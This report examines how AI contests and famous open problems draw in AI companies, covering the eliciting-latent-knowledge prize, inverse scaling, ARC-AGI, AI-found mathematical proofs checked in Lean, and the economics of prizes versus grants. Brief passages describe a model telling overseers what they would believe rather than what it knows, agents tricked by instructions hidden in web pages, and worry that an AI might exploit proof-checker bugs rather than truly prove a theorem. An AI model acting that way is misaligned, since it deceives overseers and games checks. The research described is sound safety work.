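Much of AI safety concerns questions that, unlike those in an exam, have no answer key. The Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit, ran a contest in early 2022 on "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting an AI model to report the information it holds.

The center's example is an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what the security cameras will show. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of a camera. The AI might work out that the diamond was gone, but a person watching the screen would see nothing wrong. If engineers train the AI to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?", they can reward correct answers only when they know the truth. An AI that reports what it knows would get full marks, but so would one that says whatever a person watching the screen would believe. The two give different answers only when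 the person is wrong, and the engineers can't mark those cases.

Nobody could build a test set, so the judges had to evaluate proposals by argument, trying to think of a situation in which a proposed training method would still produce the second kind of AI. The center had offered up to $50,000 for a proposal. It received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, but nobody solved the problem.

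The contest produced many ideas for about $1,400 per entry, but it gave companies no way to enter a system and win in public. AI firms have since worked on related questions. In 2023, for example, OpenAI published experiments on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. This work is poor evidence that the prize attracted AI firms, because Paul Christiano, who founded the center, had previously led similar research at OpenAI.

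The Inverse Scaling Prize, also launched in 2022, was much easier to score. The organisers wanted tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. They ran each entry on models of increasing size and checked whether the scores fell. In one successful entry, a person takes a bad bet and happens to win, and the model has to judge whether the decision was right. The lucky result misled larger models more often than smaller ones.

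The organisers offered $250,000 in prizes, including a grand prize of $100,000. They received just under 100 entries and judged that none deserved the grand prize or a second prize. They gave 11 third prizes of $5,000 each, paying out only $55,000 in total.

AI companies responded to the Inverse Scaling Prize. Anthropic and DeepMind ran the entries on their own unreleased models. Google researchers then tried the 11 winning tasks on a larger model and found that performance still got worse with size on only four of them, while on six it fell and then recovered. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI showed that the model had reversed the trend on the betting task. Responding took little effort, since the companies only had to run some questions through models they already had, and it gave them results to promote.

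Later contests have been closer to the companies' own interests. In the spring of 2025 the security firm Gray Swan and Britain's AI Security Institute invited people to trick 22 AI agents into breaking their rules, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent would read. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 worked. Anthropic has since published its models' results on a test made from these attacks. In August 2025 OpenAI set a challenge itself, offering outsiders $500,000 to find unknown flaws in one of its open models.

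Both these contests deal with failures that are easier to demonstrate than latent knowledge. A tester can see whether an attack made an agent break a rule, and customers won't trust an agent that strangers can control. A model that hides what it knows might be more dangerous, but a firm would have trouble proving that its model had stopped.

### What the firms were after

Firms put serious money into challenges from which they expected a product, good recruits or publicity. Google could get all three from the car races. IBM could get recruits and publicity from chess, but hardly anything from a school exam. A fair test was not enough to attract a firm, as the Allen Institute found, and it was not always necessary, as the translating telephone shows.

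Naming a challenge probably matters most when a firm could benefit from a solution but isn't sure that anyone can find one, or doesn't know whom to hire. Firms will work on a problem anyway if the market is already obvious, as it was for translation and spam filters. A self-copying factory offers them so little in the near future that naming it makes no difference. Firms can also discover talented people without a contest. Apple's assistant Siri, for example, grew out of CALO, a DARPA programme that paid researchers in advance.

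There are too few cases to be confident about any of this. Leaving mathematics aside, four of Reddy's challenges eventually had some kind of refereed test (chess, translation, cars and science exams), and firms spent heavily on the first three. If those four were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the share of such challenges that attract firms would run from 19% to 99%, but they are neither random nor independent. Carnegie Mellon, where Reddy worked, ran the Fredkin Prize, trained IBM's chess team and supplied half of Google's first car engineers, so part of the apparent effect of contests may be due to one unusually good university.

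The verdicts also change with time. In March 2004, anyone sorting these challenges would have counted driverless cars as a failure, because a vehicle had got stuck seven miles into the Mojave Desert and no one had won the prize.

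## Open mathematics problems and the ARC-AGI tests as challenges to AI companies

Mathematicians have published lists of unsolved problems since 1900, and technology firms ignored them for most of that time. In 2026 AI companies tried thousands of such problems and made progress on hundreds. They solved two of the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The problems and prizes had barely changed, so they alone can't explain why the companies began working on them when they did.

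### The lists and who pays for them

| Challenge | Organiser | Money on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Hilbert's 23 problems (1900) | David Hilbert; nobody maintains the list | None |
| Erdős's prizes (until his death in 1996) | Paul Erdős, from his own pocket; colleagues have honoured them since | Mostly $25 to $10,000 a problem |
| Millennium Prize Problems (2000) | Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation | $1 million for each of seven |
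| IMO Grand Challenge (2019) | Researchers at Microsoft and several universities | None |
| Erdős Problems website (2023) | Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at Manchester, with volunteers | None of its own |
| AIMO Prize (2023) | XTX Markets, a London trading firm | $10 million fund |

Apart from the prizes, these lists cost very little to run. Hilbert presented his in a lecture. Bloom's website, which has a page for each of more than 1,000 problems, needs hosting and people's spare time. The Clay Institute set aside $7 million but has yet to pay any of it to a solver. Grigori Perelman, the first to solve one of the seven problems, turned the money down. The rules also require a two-year wait after publication, so nobody can collect for a solution published in 2026 before 2028.

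Only the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize were meant for machines. The goal of both was an AI that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students. The Grand Challenge required proofs that a computer could check. The AIMO Prize offered $5 million for the first openly shared model to reach the gold-medal standard, and smaller prizes for progress.

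### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six Olympiad problems and scored 35 out of 42, just enough for a gold medal. About one in nine contestants received gold. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, OpenAI's core team of three people spent two months on the final push. They also relied on models and tools that the rest of the company had built.

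Neither company had met the Grand Challenge as its founders wrote it, because both models wrote their proofs in English. Neither could win AIMO's $5 million without publishing its model. The AIMO money did attract the chip maker Nvidia, which won a progress prize of $262,144 in 2025 with an open model. Nvidia sells more chips when other people run free models, so it loses little by publishing its own.

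AI systems took longer to solve research problems. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice-president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had only found solutions already in print. Bloom had listed the problems as open on his website because he didn't know of those papers. To rule out mistakes like this, eleven mathematicians created First Proof, a set of ten problems from their own unpublished work, and gave AI systems a week to solve them. In *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, Harvey (2026) credited OpenAI with solving five. The organisers invited companies to take part in the second batch, but three of the four systems they tested came from universities and the other came from OpenAI.

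On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a 1946 conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points one unit apart gives *n* − 1 such pairs. A well-chosen square grid gives slightly more, about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*), where *c* is a constant and *c*/log log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. The model found that some do, with more than *n*^(1 + *δ*) pairs for a fixed *δ* above zero and arbitrarily large *n*. Erdős had offered $500 for settling the question.

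The Navier-Stokes problem, one of Clay's seven prize problems, was solved in September. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that some tiny part of it begins to move infinitely fast. Two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had found a promising approach, which was to add together infinitely many well-behaved flows, in layers, so that the combined flow blew up. But the combined flow needed a rough outside force, and Clay's version of the problem requires a smooth one.

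OpenAI ran about 10,000 AI agents on this last step and had a proof after 88 hours. A researcher at the company put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. As with AlphaFold, a company finished work that academics had begun.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, out of about 4,000 it had tried. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reported that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems, about 6% of all it tried, and to have solved special cases of another 27%.

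OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive subscription. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this costs $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same, trying all 4,000 problems cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem on which the model made progress. At the $150,000 a year assumed earlier for IBM's engineers, $11,000 would pay a mathematician for less than a month.

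One of the October results, which took more effort than the rest, was a step towards the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for large enough *s* is

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from a well-understood set at −2, −4, −6 and so on, every *s* at which the function is zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. This matters because the zeros control how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. If no zero has a real part above *θ*, the standard estimate for the number of primes below *x* is wrong by at most about *x*^*θ*.

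The October paper proved this for *θ* = 7/8. There are about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ primes below 10¹⁶, and with *θ* = 7/8 the estimate could be off by about 10¹⁴, more than a third of the total. Under the full hypothesis, the error is around 10⁸, less than one part in a million.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Clay problem by the end of the year. Alpöge had guided Claude for months, according to a Quanta report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

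### Money, fame or ease of checking

Prize money explains very little of why AI companies work on these problems. OpenAI spent several million dollars on a problem that pays $1 million, and the $500 prize for the Erdős conjecture is negligible to a company of its size. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) mentions the "million-dollar bounty" on the Riemann hypothesis, but as a sign of how hard the problem is. Claude's attempt in August did not prove the hypothesis, but it raised the known lower bound on the share of zeros that satisfy it from 41.6% to 67.2%.

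Fame mattered more for the biggest problems. OpenAI admits that it took up Navier-Stokes after hearing rumours that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a Clay problem. They hadn't quite done so, but they had solved several related problems. A company that only wanted to test its model could have used a less famous problem and fewer agents. But fame can't explain the choice of most of the 4,000 problems, which few people outside the relevant specialities had heard of.

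AI could once attempt only problems whose answers were easy to check. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves computer programs by trial and error, so it needs a score to raise or lower. Such a score is one of the features Hassabis looks for in a problem. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and slightly improved the best known answer on 23. It matched the best answer on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a list of open problems whose solutions a computer can check.

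By October 2026 this limit mattered less. Only 21% of OpenAI's results were counterexamples, which are often easy to verify, and only 42% came with a complete computer-checked proof. Human experts would have to read the rest.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes OpenAI as saying that it tried the Erdős problems to test whether advanced models could contribute to frontier research. This explanation is convincing because AI companies need hard questions whose answers their models can't have memorised. Truly open problems meet that need even when they are public, because nobody knows the answers. Mathematicians had spent a century collecting such problems, sorting them by importance and publishing them free.

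The cost of attempting a problem had also fallen sharply. DeepMind had to put a team on proteins for four years, whereas OpenAI could give a mathematics problem to a model it had built for other purposes. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, puts the cost of the computing needed to find solutions to ten open problems at roughly $2,000 in total. The lists probably influenced which problems the models worked on far more than how much the companies spent on building the models. They therefore drew in little additional spending, perhaps a few million dollars, even though the mathematics was worth far more.

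### How Lean acts as a referee

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write a statement and its proof as code. Leonardo de Moura began it at Microsoft Research in 2013. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions and from earlier results. The check is the same whether a person or a machine wrote the proof, and it doesn't depend on how elegant the proof is. Volunteers have built a shared library, Mathlib, so that new proofs can start from thousands of known results. Like the Protein Data Bank, Mathlib makes refereeing look easy because other people have already done most of the work.

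Naming a challenge helped build up Lean too. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, was unsure of one of his own proofs. Johan Commelin, a mathematician who used Lean, feared that he might spend two years checking it and that no one would care, so he asked Scholze to say publicly that the work mattered (Quanta Magazine, 2021). Scholze did so in a blog post that December, offering no money, and volunteers completed the check in 2022.

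Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a much bigger job, with 17 million lines of Lean and no readable paper. Volunteers certified it within a day by checking four things, which Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out:

1. The formal statement has to mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Academics had already written one for Mathlib, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports, and experts had vetted it.
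2. The code has to compile. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. The code has to prove that exact statement. Two independent tools compared what Alpöge had proved with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
4. Every step has to be valid. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the whole proof.

The fourth check had become harder to take for granted. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. He had not seen an AI do this unless somebody asked it to. His answer was a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof, and the volunteers used it on Alpöge's code.

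People still have to do the first check, that the formal statement matches the original problem. If someone defined the zeta function wrongly, so that it had no zeros, the "Riemann hypothesis" would be true only because there were no zeros to check, and Lean would accept the proof. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was public before anyone had a proof, as a challenge problem requires. Four days after OpenAI's October results, Leech and colleagues warned that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

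Results without a Lean proof were riskier. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three papers because a sign error ruined the argument in one and the other two depended on it. Another 14 needed repairs, though Leech and colleagues consider that normal in research mathematics. Checking by hand is also slow. Alessandro Masullo shared his own draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, more than 900 pages long, months before Alpöge's announcement, and mathematicians were still checking it afterwards.

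### ARC-AGI

In the ARC-AGI challenge, the organisers invent the problems. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published the first version in 2019 because he thought AI tests rewarded memory and practice. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles easy. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, keeps some of the puzzles hidden, runs yearly contests with prize funds of around $1 million, and verifies scores for companies.

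To win a prize, entrants must publish their code and use a limited amount of computing. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models private, so they have competed for the verified score and not for the money. In December 2024, ARC Prize announced that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on the first version of the test, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. It estimated that the first run cost about $20 a puzzle. At the same rate, the second would cost over $3,400 a puzzle, or about $340,000 for the 100 puzzles, which OpenAI was willing to spend for the score and the publicity. ARC Prize later revised its cost estimates upwards.

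The foundation has had to keep replacing the test. Chollet and colleagues' paper *ARC-AGI-2* reports that o3 scored 3% on the second version in May 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on it in November 2026. The third version, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. Players must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and the score also depends on how many moves they take compared with people. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that people could solve every game and that the leading AI models scored under 1%. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%.

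It did so on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize's results, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup, so which company looks ahead depends on which OpenAI score one uses. A funder comparing companies should use the standard figure. The adapted one is better evidence of what the model can do with suitable software around it.

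People disagree about what such scores mean. Chollet said in 2024 that doing well on his test did not amount to general intelligence. Hiding the puzzles stops a company from memorising the answers, but its engineers can still train a model on thousands of similar games. Marcus (2026) raised a similar doubt about mathematics in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*. He wrote that OpenAI's system might be a step towards general intelligence, or might owe its success to Lean and to artificial training data in a subject where a computer can check the answers. He complained that OpenAI had told the public too little to decide which.

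The evidence so far goes against the narrowest version of this doubt. A general-purpose OpenAI model, not trained specifically for mathematics, disproved Erdős's conjecture. But Williams points out that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding, and neither Lean nor ARC-AGI would reveal that weakness.

### What mathematicians make of it

Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) of MIT surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Worried people may have been more likely to respond. But almost all participants replied before OpenAI's October release and none had seen the Riemann proof, so the mood is unlikely to have improved since.

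The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the October release, saying, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that the sentence was widely mocked, and compares it to telling the self-taught Ramanujan that nobody had asked for his identities. Mathematicians had publicly offered prize money for solutions to some of the problems, but they expected other mathematicians to solve them. Young researchers build careers on problems like these, and none of the lists had a rule reserving some for them.

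The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to give people insight, so 17 million lines of code don't count as one. Their definition is too strict, since the code does establish that the hypothesis is true, but they are right that the challenge was meant to produce insight. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, said in March that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to require new mathematics. The Clay Institute offered its million dollars for a proof without requiring that it help people understand the result, much as Fredkin offered his prize for a win at chess. Alpöge says the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who has done much to promote Lean, as saying that "we don't even know why the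 theorem is true".

Others think the understanding will follow. Aaronson has no doubt that mathematicians who absorbed the ideas in all 372 sets of results could do new things with them, some of practical use, though he knows of no direct application yet. Human experts had already begun to understand the October step towards the Riemann hypothesis. They worked through the 199-page paper within two weeks, and one called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

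Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove something and more for explaining, checking and simplifying proofs. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences on the major AI results. A prize for the best explanation of Alpöge's proof would encourage the same work, but Lean couldn't judge it, so the sponsor would have to go back to paying human referees.

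## What economics says about challenges, prizes and grants

OpenAI spent more on the Navier-Stokes problem than the prize is worth. Space engineers did much the same when 26 teams competed for the $10 million that the X-Prize Foundation paid for a suborbital spaceflight in 2004. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) reports that the teams spent more than $100 million between them. That is nearly $4 million per team for, on average, a 1 in 26 chance of winning, which was worth less than $400,000, so most of the teams must have wanted something besides the money.

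Economists have mostly studied a simpler situation, in which a sponsor pays and researchers respond to the payment. Their results can help a funder choose between a prize and a grant, but need some adapting to apply to companies like IBM and Google.

### Who knows what a solution is worth

Wright (1983), in *The Economics of Invention Incentives*, compared patents, prizes and research contracts. A patent lets the inventor charge monopoly prices for some years, so the reward depends on what customers will pay, and no official has to guess what the invention is worth. But some people who would have bought it at a lower price go without. A prize avoids the monopoly, but the sponsor has to know the value of a solution to set the right amount. With a research contract, the sponsor has to know what the work should cost.

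Wright assumed that inventors know things the sponsor doesn't. *Prizes vs Patents* summarises his argument that, in this situation, none of the three methods (prizes, contracts and patents) gives an ideal result, and the best choice depends on what the sponsor can find out. Prizes and contracts suit a vaccine against a well-understood disease, while patents suit the many inventions whose worth becomes clear only once they are on sale.

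The chance of success matters too. Suppose a researcher privately thinks an idea has a 5% chance of working and would cost $1 million to try. A contract that covers the cost is still attractive, because it pays whether or not the idea works, but a prize is attractive only if it is above $20 million. A prize therefore makes researchers act on what they believe about their chances, while a grant committee has to rely on what they write in the application. Grants also pay for effort rather than results, so they may give researchers little reason to work hard at things the funder can't see. *Push or Pull?* (Rietzke, 2015) questions whether this weakness makes grants worse than prizes.

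The sponsor of a common task without a prize, such as CASP, has even less to do, because it only has to recognise a solution. Each competitor decides what a solution would be worth to itself, so a problem that matters greatly to the public but offers competitors little may attract nobody.

Economists have looked for ways to set rewards when the sponsor doesn't know what an invention is worth. Shavell and van Ypersele (2001), in *Rewards versus Intellectual Property Rights*, show that letting inventors choose between a government reward and a patent is better than offering patents alone, but admit that the information needed to set the rewards is hard to get. *Prizes vs Patents* describes Michael Kremer's 1998 proposal to get this information from an auction. The government would auction a patent to discover its market price, pay the inventor at least double that, and usually make the invention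 free to all. It would occasionally sell the patent to the highest bidder, to give bidders a reason to bid honestly.

Inventors also have to trust the sponsor to pay. John Harrison solved the longitude problem in the 1750s but had to wait until 1773 for even part of his money. In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation addressed this problem by signing binding contracts. They promised $1.5 billion to top up the price of a pneumococcal vaccine for poor countries, provided the makers charged no more than $3.50 a dose. Poor countries adopted it about five years faster than a rotavirus vaccine, which had no such arrangement. But the pneumococcal vaccines were already in late-stage development, and Kremer and his co-authors say nobody knows what would have happened without the promise. It is also unknown how AlphaFold would have developed without CASP.

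### A cash prize or a contract to build it

A sponsor often wants both an idea and the product made from it. A defence ministry that needs thousands of a new vehicle, for instance, could reward the inventor with either cash or the contract to make them. *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation* (Che, Iossa and Rey, 2020) analyses which reward is better.

They assume that the ministry can't see how hard the inventor works but can measure how good the invention is. Several firms could make the vehicle, and each knows its own costs, but the ministry doesn't. No firm will accept a contract if it expects to lose money, and the ministry can't pay more than the project is worth.

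If the ministry knew everyone's costs, it should follow common sense and give the inventor a cash prize and the cheapest manufacturer the contract. When costs are private, whoever gets the contract makes a profit, because the ministry can't push the price down to a cost it doesn't know. Since some firm has to get that profit, the ministry can use it to reward the inventor.

In an invented example, the inventor and one rival each have costs equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and $10 million. The lower bidder wins and receives the amount of the other's bid. The ministry then gives the inventor a head start of $1 million, so that the rival wins only by being more than $1 million cheaper, and adjusts the payments to match. On average the inventor's profit rises by about $500,000, but the ministry pays only about $93,000 more, because most of the extra profit comes from the rival's profit.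 A cash prize worth the same to the inventor would cost the ministry the whole $500,000. A larger head start becomes expensive, because the work goes more often to the firm with higher costs.

Che and colleagues conclude that the ministry should favour the inventor of a good design when it awards the contract, and put the inventor of a poor one at a disadvantage. It should add cash only for very valuable inventions, and give it all to one inventor. If the value of the invention can't be written into a contract beforehand, the ministry should never put the inventor at a disadvantage, but the contract is still the main reward. South Korea similarly favours companies that propose public building projects. When the project goes out to tender, the proposer gets a bonus of 5% of the total score, or 10% if the authority accepts the proposal unchanged.

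By this reasoning DARPA, which paid the winners of its desert races in cash, might have offered an advantage in later orders for self-driving trucks. But a university can't manufacture trucks, and Che and colleagues find that a sponsor should keep invention and production more separate when inventors are poor producers. They also assume that the sponsor is the only customer. Google hoped to sell taxi rides, a much larger market than the army, and that prospect gave it the incentive that a follow-on contract gives an inventor in their model.

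### Medals for farm machinery

Brunt and colleagues tested whether prizes work by studying a century of records from the Royal Agricultural Society of England. Between 1839 and 1939 the society held a show almost every year and announced a year ahead which kinds of machine it would give prizes for. Its engineers tried out reapers on a working farm at harvest time and measured how hard horses had to pull each plough. Inventors entered 15,032 machines and won 1,986 awards.

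The judges could withhold a prize. In 1877 the society offered a gold medal for a machine that would bind cut corn into sheaves, but the judges decided that no entry, including one from the American manufacturer Cyrus McCormick, was good enough. McCormick won the medal a year later with an improved version.

Brunt and colleagues compared years when the society offered more for a kind of machine with years when it offered less, adjusting for general trends. Doubling the prize money brought in about 7% more entrants, and each additional medal about 12% more. Doubling the number of cash prizes brought in 23% more, but raising their average size slightly reduced entries. A typical cash prize was worth a third of the sale price of a single machine, so it can't have paid for the development work. But winners could advertise that the society had approved their product.

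After allowing for cash prizes, gold medals seemed to attract about 22% more entrants, though that difference could be due to chance. Without that adjustment the estimate is 53%, but the society tended to offer gold medals for machines that also had large cash prizes.

Brunt and colleagues also counted patents, because more entries do not necessarily mean more inventions. They found no clear link between prizes and patents over the whole century, but they did find one between 1856 and 1872. In those years the society covered different groups of machines in a fixed three-year rotation, so it couldn't favour whatever inventors were already working on. Each additional medal was associated with about 8% more patents, and doubling the prize money with less than 1% more. When they counted only patents whose owners later paid £50 to renew them, the figure for each medal rose to 18%.

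The rotation makes this more convincing than most evidence about prizes, but it lasted only 17 years, and both medal estimates weaken after accounting for the prize money. Brunt and colleagues found no sign that the prizes merely drew inventors away from other farm machines. They admit that some inventors may have held back ideas until the relevant prize was offered, which would exaggerate the effect.

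Even a sponsor who offers only a medal has to pay for a fair test, which can cost far more than the prizes. The society's machine trials cost about £2,000 a year by 1878, whereas its cash prizes averaged around £150 a show. The expense of the trials was a major reason why it later cut the number of competitions.

The Royal Society of Arts, another British society, had less success with prizes. *Prestige and Profit* examines several thousand that it awarded between 1750 and 1850, and finds that people who had invented something they could sell usually skipped the prize and took out a patent. The society at first refused prizes to patented inventions, whereas the agricultural society let inventors have both. AI companies have made a similar choice by staying out of contests that would require them to publish their best models. In *Inventing Prizes*, Khan warns that the famous stories used to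 argue for prizes, including the one about longitude, may be misleading.

### How many competitors to let in

Many economists have advised sponsors to admit few competitors, in some models only two, because each additional rival lowers everyone's chance of winning and therefore their incentive to try. Yet sponsors usually let anyone enter. In 2006 the film-rental company Netflix offered $1 million for a 10% improvement in its recommendations, and 5,169 individuals and teams submitted entries.

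*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) tested this advice with data from 9,661 contests on 645 problems at TopCoder, a website where skilled programmers compete to write algorithms. TopCoder ran several contests at once on the same problem, with different numbers of competitors, so the researchers could separate the effect of the number of competitors from the difficulty of the problem.

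Scores fell at every level when there were more rivals, which fits the idea that people try less hard. The best score fell less than the rest because, with more people trying, someone was more likely to find an unusually good approach. The loss of effort outweighed this benefit for problems within a single area of knowledge, but more competitors improved the winning entry for problems that combined several areas, where nobody could tell in advance which approach would work.

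If each of *n* competitors independently has a chance *p* of solving a problem, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If two competitors each have a 5% chance of solving a problem, the sponsor has about a 10% chance of getting a solution. With twenty competitors, the sponsor's chance rises to 56%, even if the added competition discourages them enough to lower each one's chance to 4%. On a routine problem that each competitor has a 90% chance of solving, two competitors already give the sponsor a 99% chance, so the effort of another eighteen would be almost entirely wasted.

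This arithmetic depends on the competitors trying different things. If all twenty use the same method, like the speech researchers Rodney Brooks complained about, they will probably fail together. Larger contests may also reduce effort less than the older models suggest. Korpeoglu (2015) points out that the runner-up tends to be better in a large contest, so winning takes more effort.

TopCoder's competitors were individuals solving short problems. A company that has to pay a team for several years risks more by entering, but a large field of weaker rivals need not deter it. DeepMind entered CASP when dozens of academic groups were already competing there.

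### A simple model of firms and funders

These studies say little about a company for which the prize hardly matters. The following model is a made-up illustration and doesn't come from the literature. Suppose that a firm takes up a challenge if

*p* × (*R* + *B*) > *C*

where *p* is its chance of success, *R* is the prize and *C* is the cost of trying. *B* is everything else that the firm gains by succeeding, including publicity, recruits, technology it can reuse and proof to itself that its methods work.

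IBM reportedly spent about $5 million on Deep Blue. Suppose winning was worth $50 million to the company, a tenth of its estimate of the publicity from the 1997 match. Without the Fredkin Prize, IBM would have needed a 10% chance of success to justify the project. The $100,000 prize reduced the required chance to 9.98%. To attract such a company, a sponsor would do better to increase *B*, the value of winning apart from the prize, for example by choosing a famous opponent or a test that everyone trusts.

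The model leaves out what a firm loses by failing in public, a loss IBM might have faced if Watson had done badly in the school science exam.

The funder's decision is different. Let *V* be the value of a solution to the public if it is freely available. A challenge is worth

λ × *q* × *s* × *V* − *K*

where λ is the chance that it brings in a firm that would otherwise have stayed out, *q* is that firm's chance of success, *s* is the share of the value that the firm makes public, and *K* is the running cost. A grant is worth

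*g* × *V* − *G*

where *g* is its chance of success and *G* is its cost.

Suppose that *V* = 1,000, *K* = 20 and *G* = 150, all in millions of dollars, and that *q* = 0.6, *s* = 0.7 and *g* = 0.2. The firm is three times as likely to succeed as the grant-holders because it can afford a larger team. The grant is worth 0.2 × 1,000 − 150 = 50, and the challenge is worth 420λ − 20.

| Option | Net value ($ million) | Net value per public dollar |
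|---|---|---|
| Grant | 50 | $0.33 |
| Challenge, λ = 0.1 | 22 | $1.10 |
| Challenge, λ = 1/6 | 50 | $2.50 |
| Challenge, λ = 0.3 | 106 | $5.30 |

The two are worth the same when λ is 1/6, or about 17%. Above that, a funder who can do only one thing about this problem should name the challenge.

Value per dollar matters more to a funder that doesn't have enough money for all its problems. By that measure, the challenge is ahead once λ exceeds about 6%. If λ is 10%, the $150 million for one grant would pay for seven challenges on different problems, worth 154 in all. But the funder would have to find seven problems as suitable as the first, and the published lists of grand challenges suggest that this is difficult.

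The result is also sensitive to *s*. If the firm kept nine-tenths of the value, the challenge would be worth at most 40, even if it were certain to bring the firm in, and the grant would always be better. A funder can require winners to publish their work, but the firm may then stay away, which lowers λ.

λ is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, and sponsors can easily think it is higher than it is. Thomas Kalil, who promoted prizes in the Clinton and Obama White Houses, told Stanford Social Innovation Review that some large ones had failed because industry was moving faster than people expected. In those cases λ was close to zero. American agencies had sponsored more than 840 prizes by July 2018, and Kalil had seen proposals with a purse too small for the problem, or with no clear definition of winning. He supports prizes strongly but doesn't consider them a substitute for grants or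 contracts.

The comparison favors the grant in one way, by assuming that nobody would have done the research without it. If there were a 50% chance that the researchers would have found the money elsewhere, the grant would be worth 0.5 × 200 − 150, a loss of 50. People who doubt that challenges change what firms do should also ask whether grants change what researchers do.

### What the model leaves out

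Maurer and Scotchmer argue that one can compare ways of paying for research only for a particular kind of problem. The example above is even narrower, because it treats the challenge and the grant as unrelated alternatives.

A funder can offer both a challenge and a grant, although some of the effort will then be duplicated. With λ at 0.3, the challenge alone is worth 106. Adding the grant raises the total to about 131, if the two succeed or fail independently. The grant adds about 25 rather than 50 because both sometimes find a solution and the public needs only one. The model leaves out any useful work that the firm's engineers would otherwise have done.

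Delay can reverse the result. DeepMind first entered CASP 24 years after the competition began. If the firm's solution arrives 24 years after the grant's would have, and the funder discounts future benefits by 3% a year, the challenge at λ = 0.3 is worth 42 instead of 106, slightly less than the grant. The model also leaves out the possibility that the firm would have solved the problem anyway, only later. Deep Blue was about nine years ahead of ordinary chess programs. At the same discount rate, having a solution nine years early is worth only about 23% of the solution's full value.

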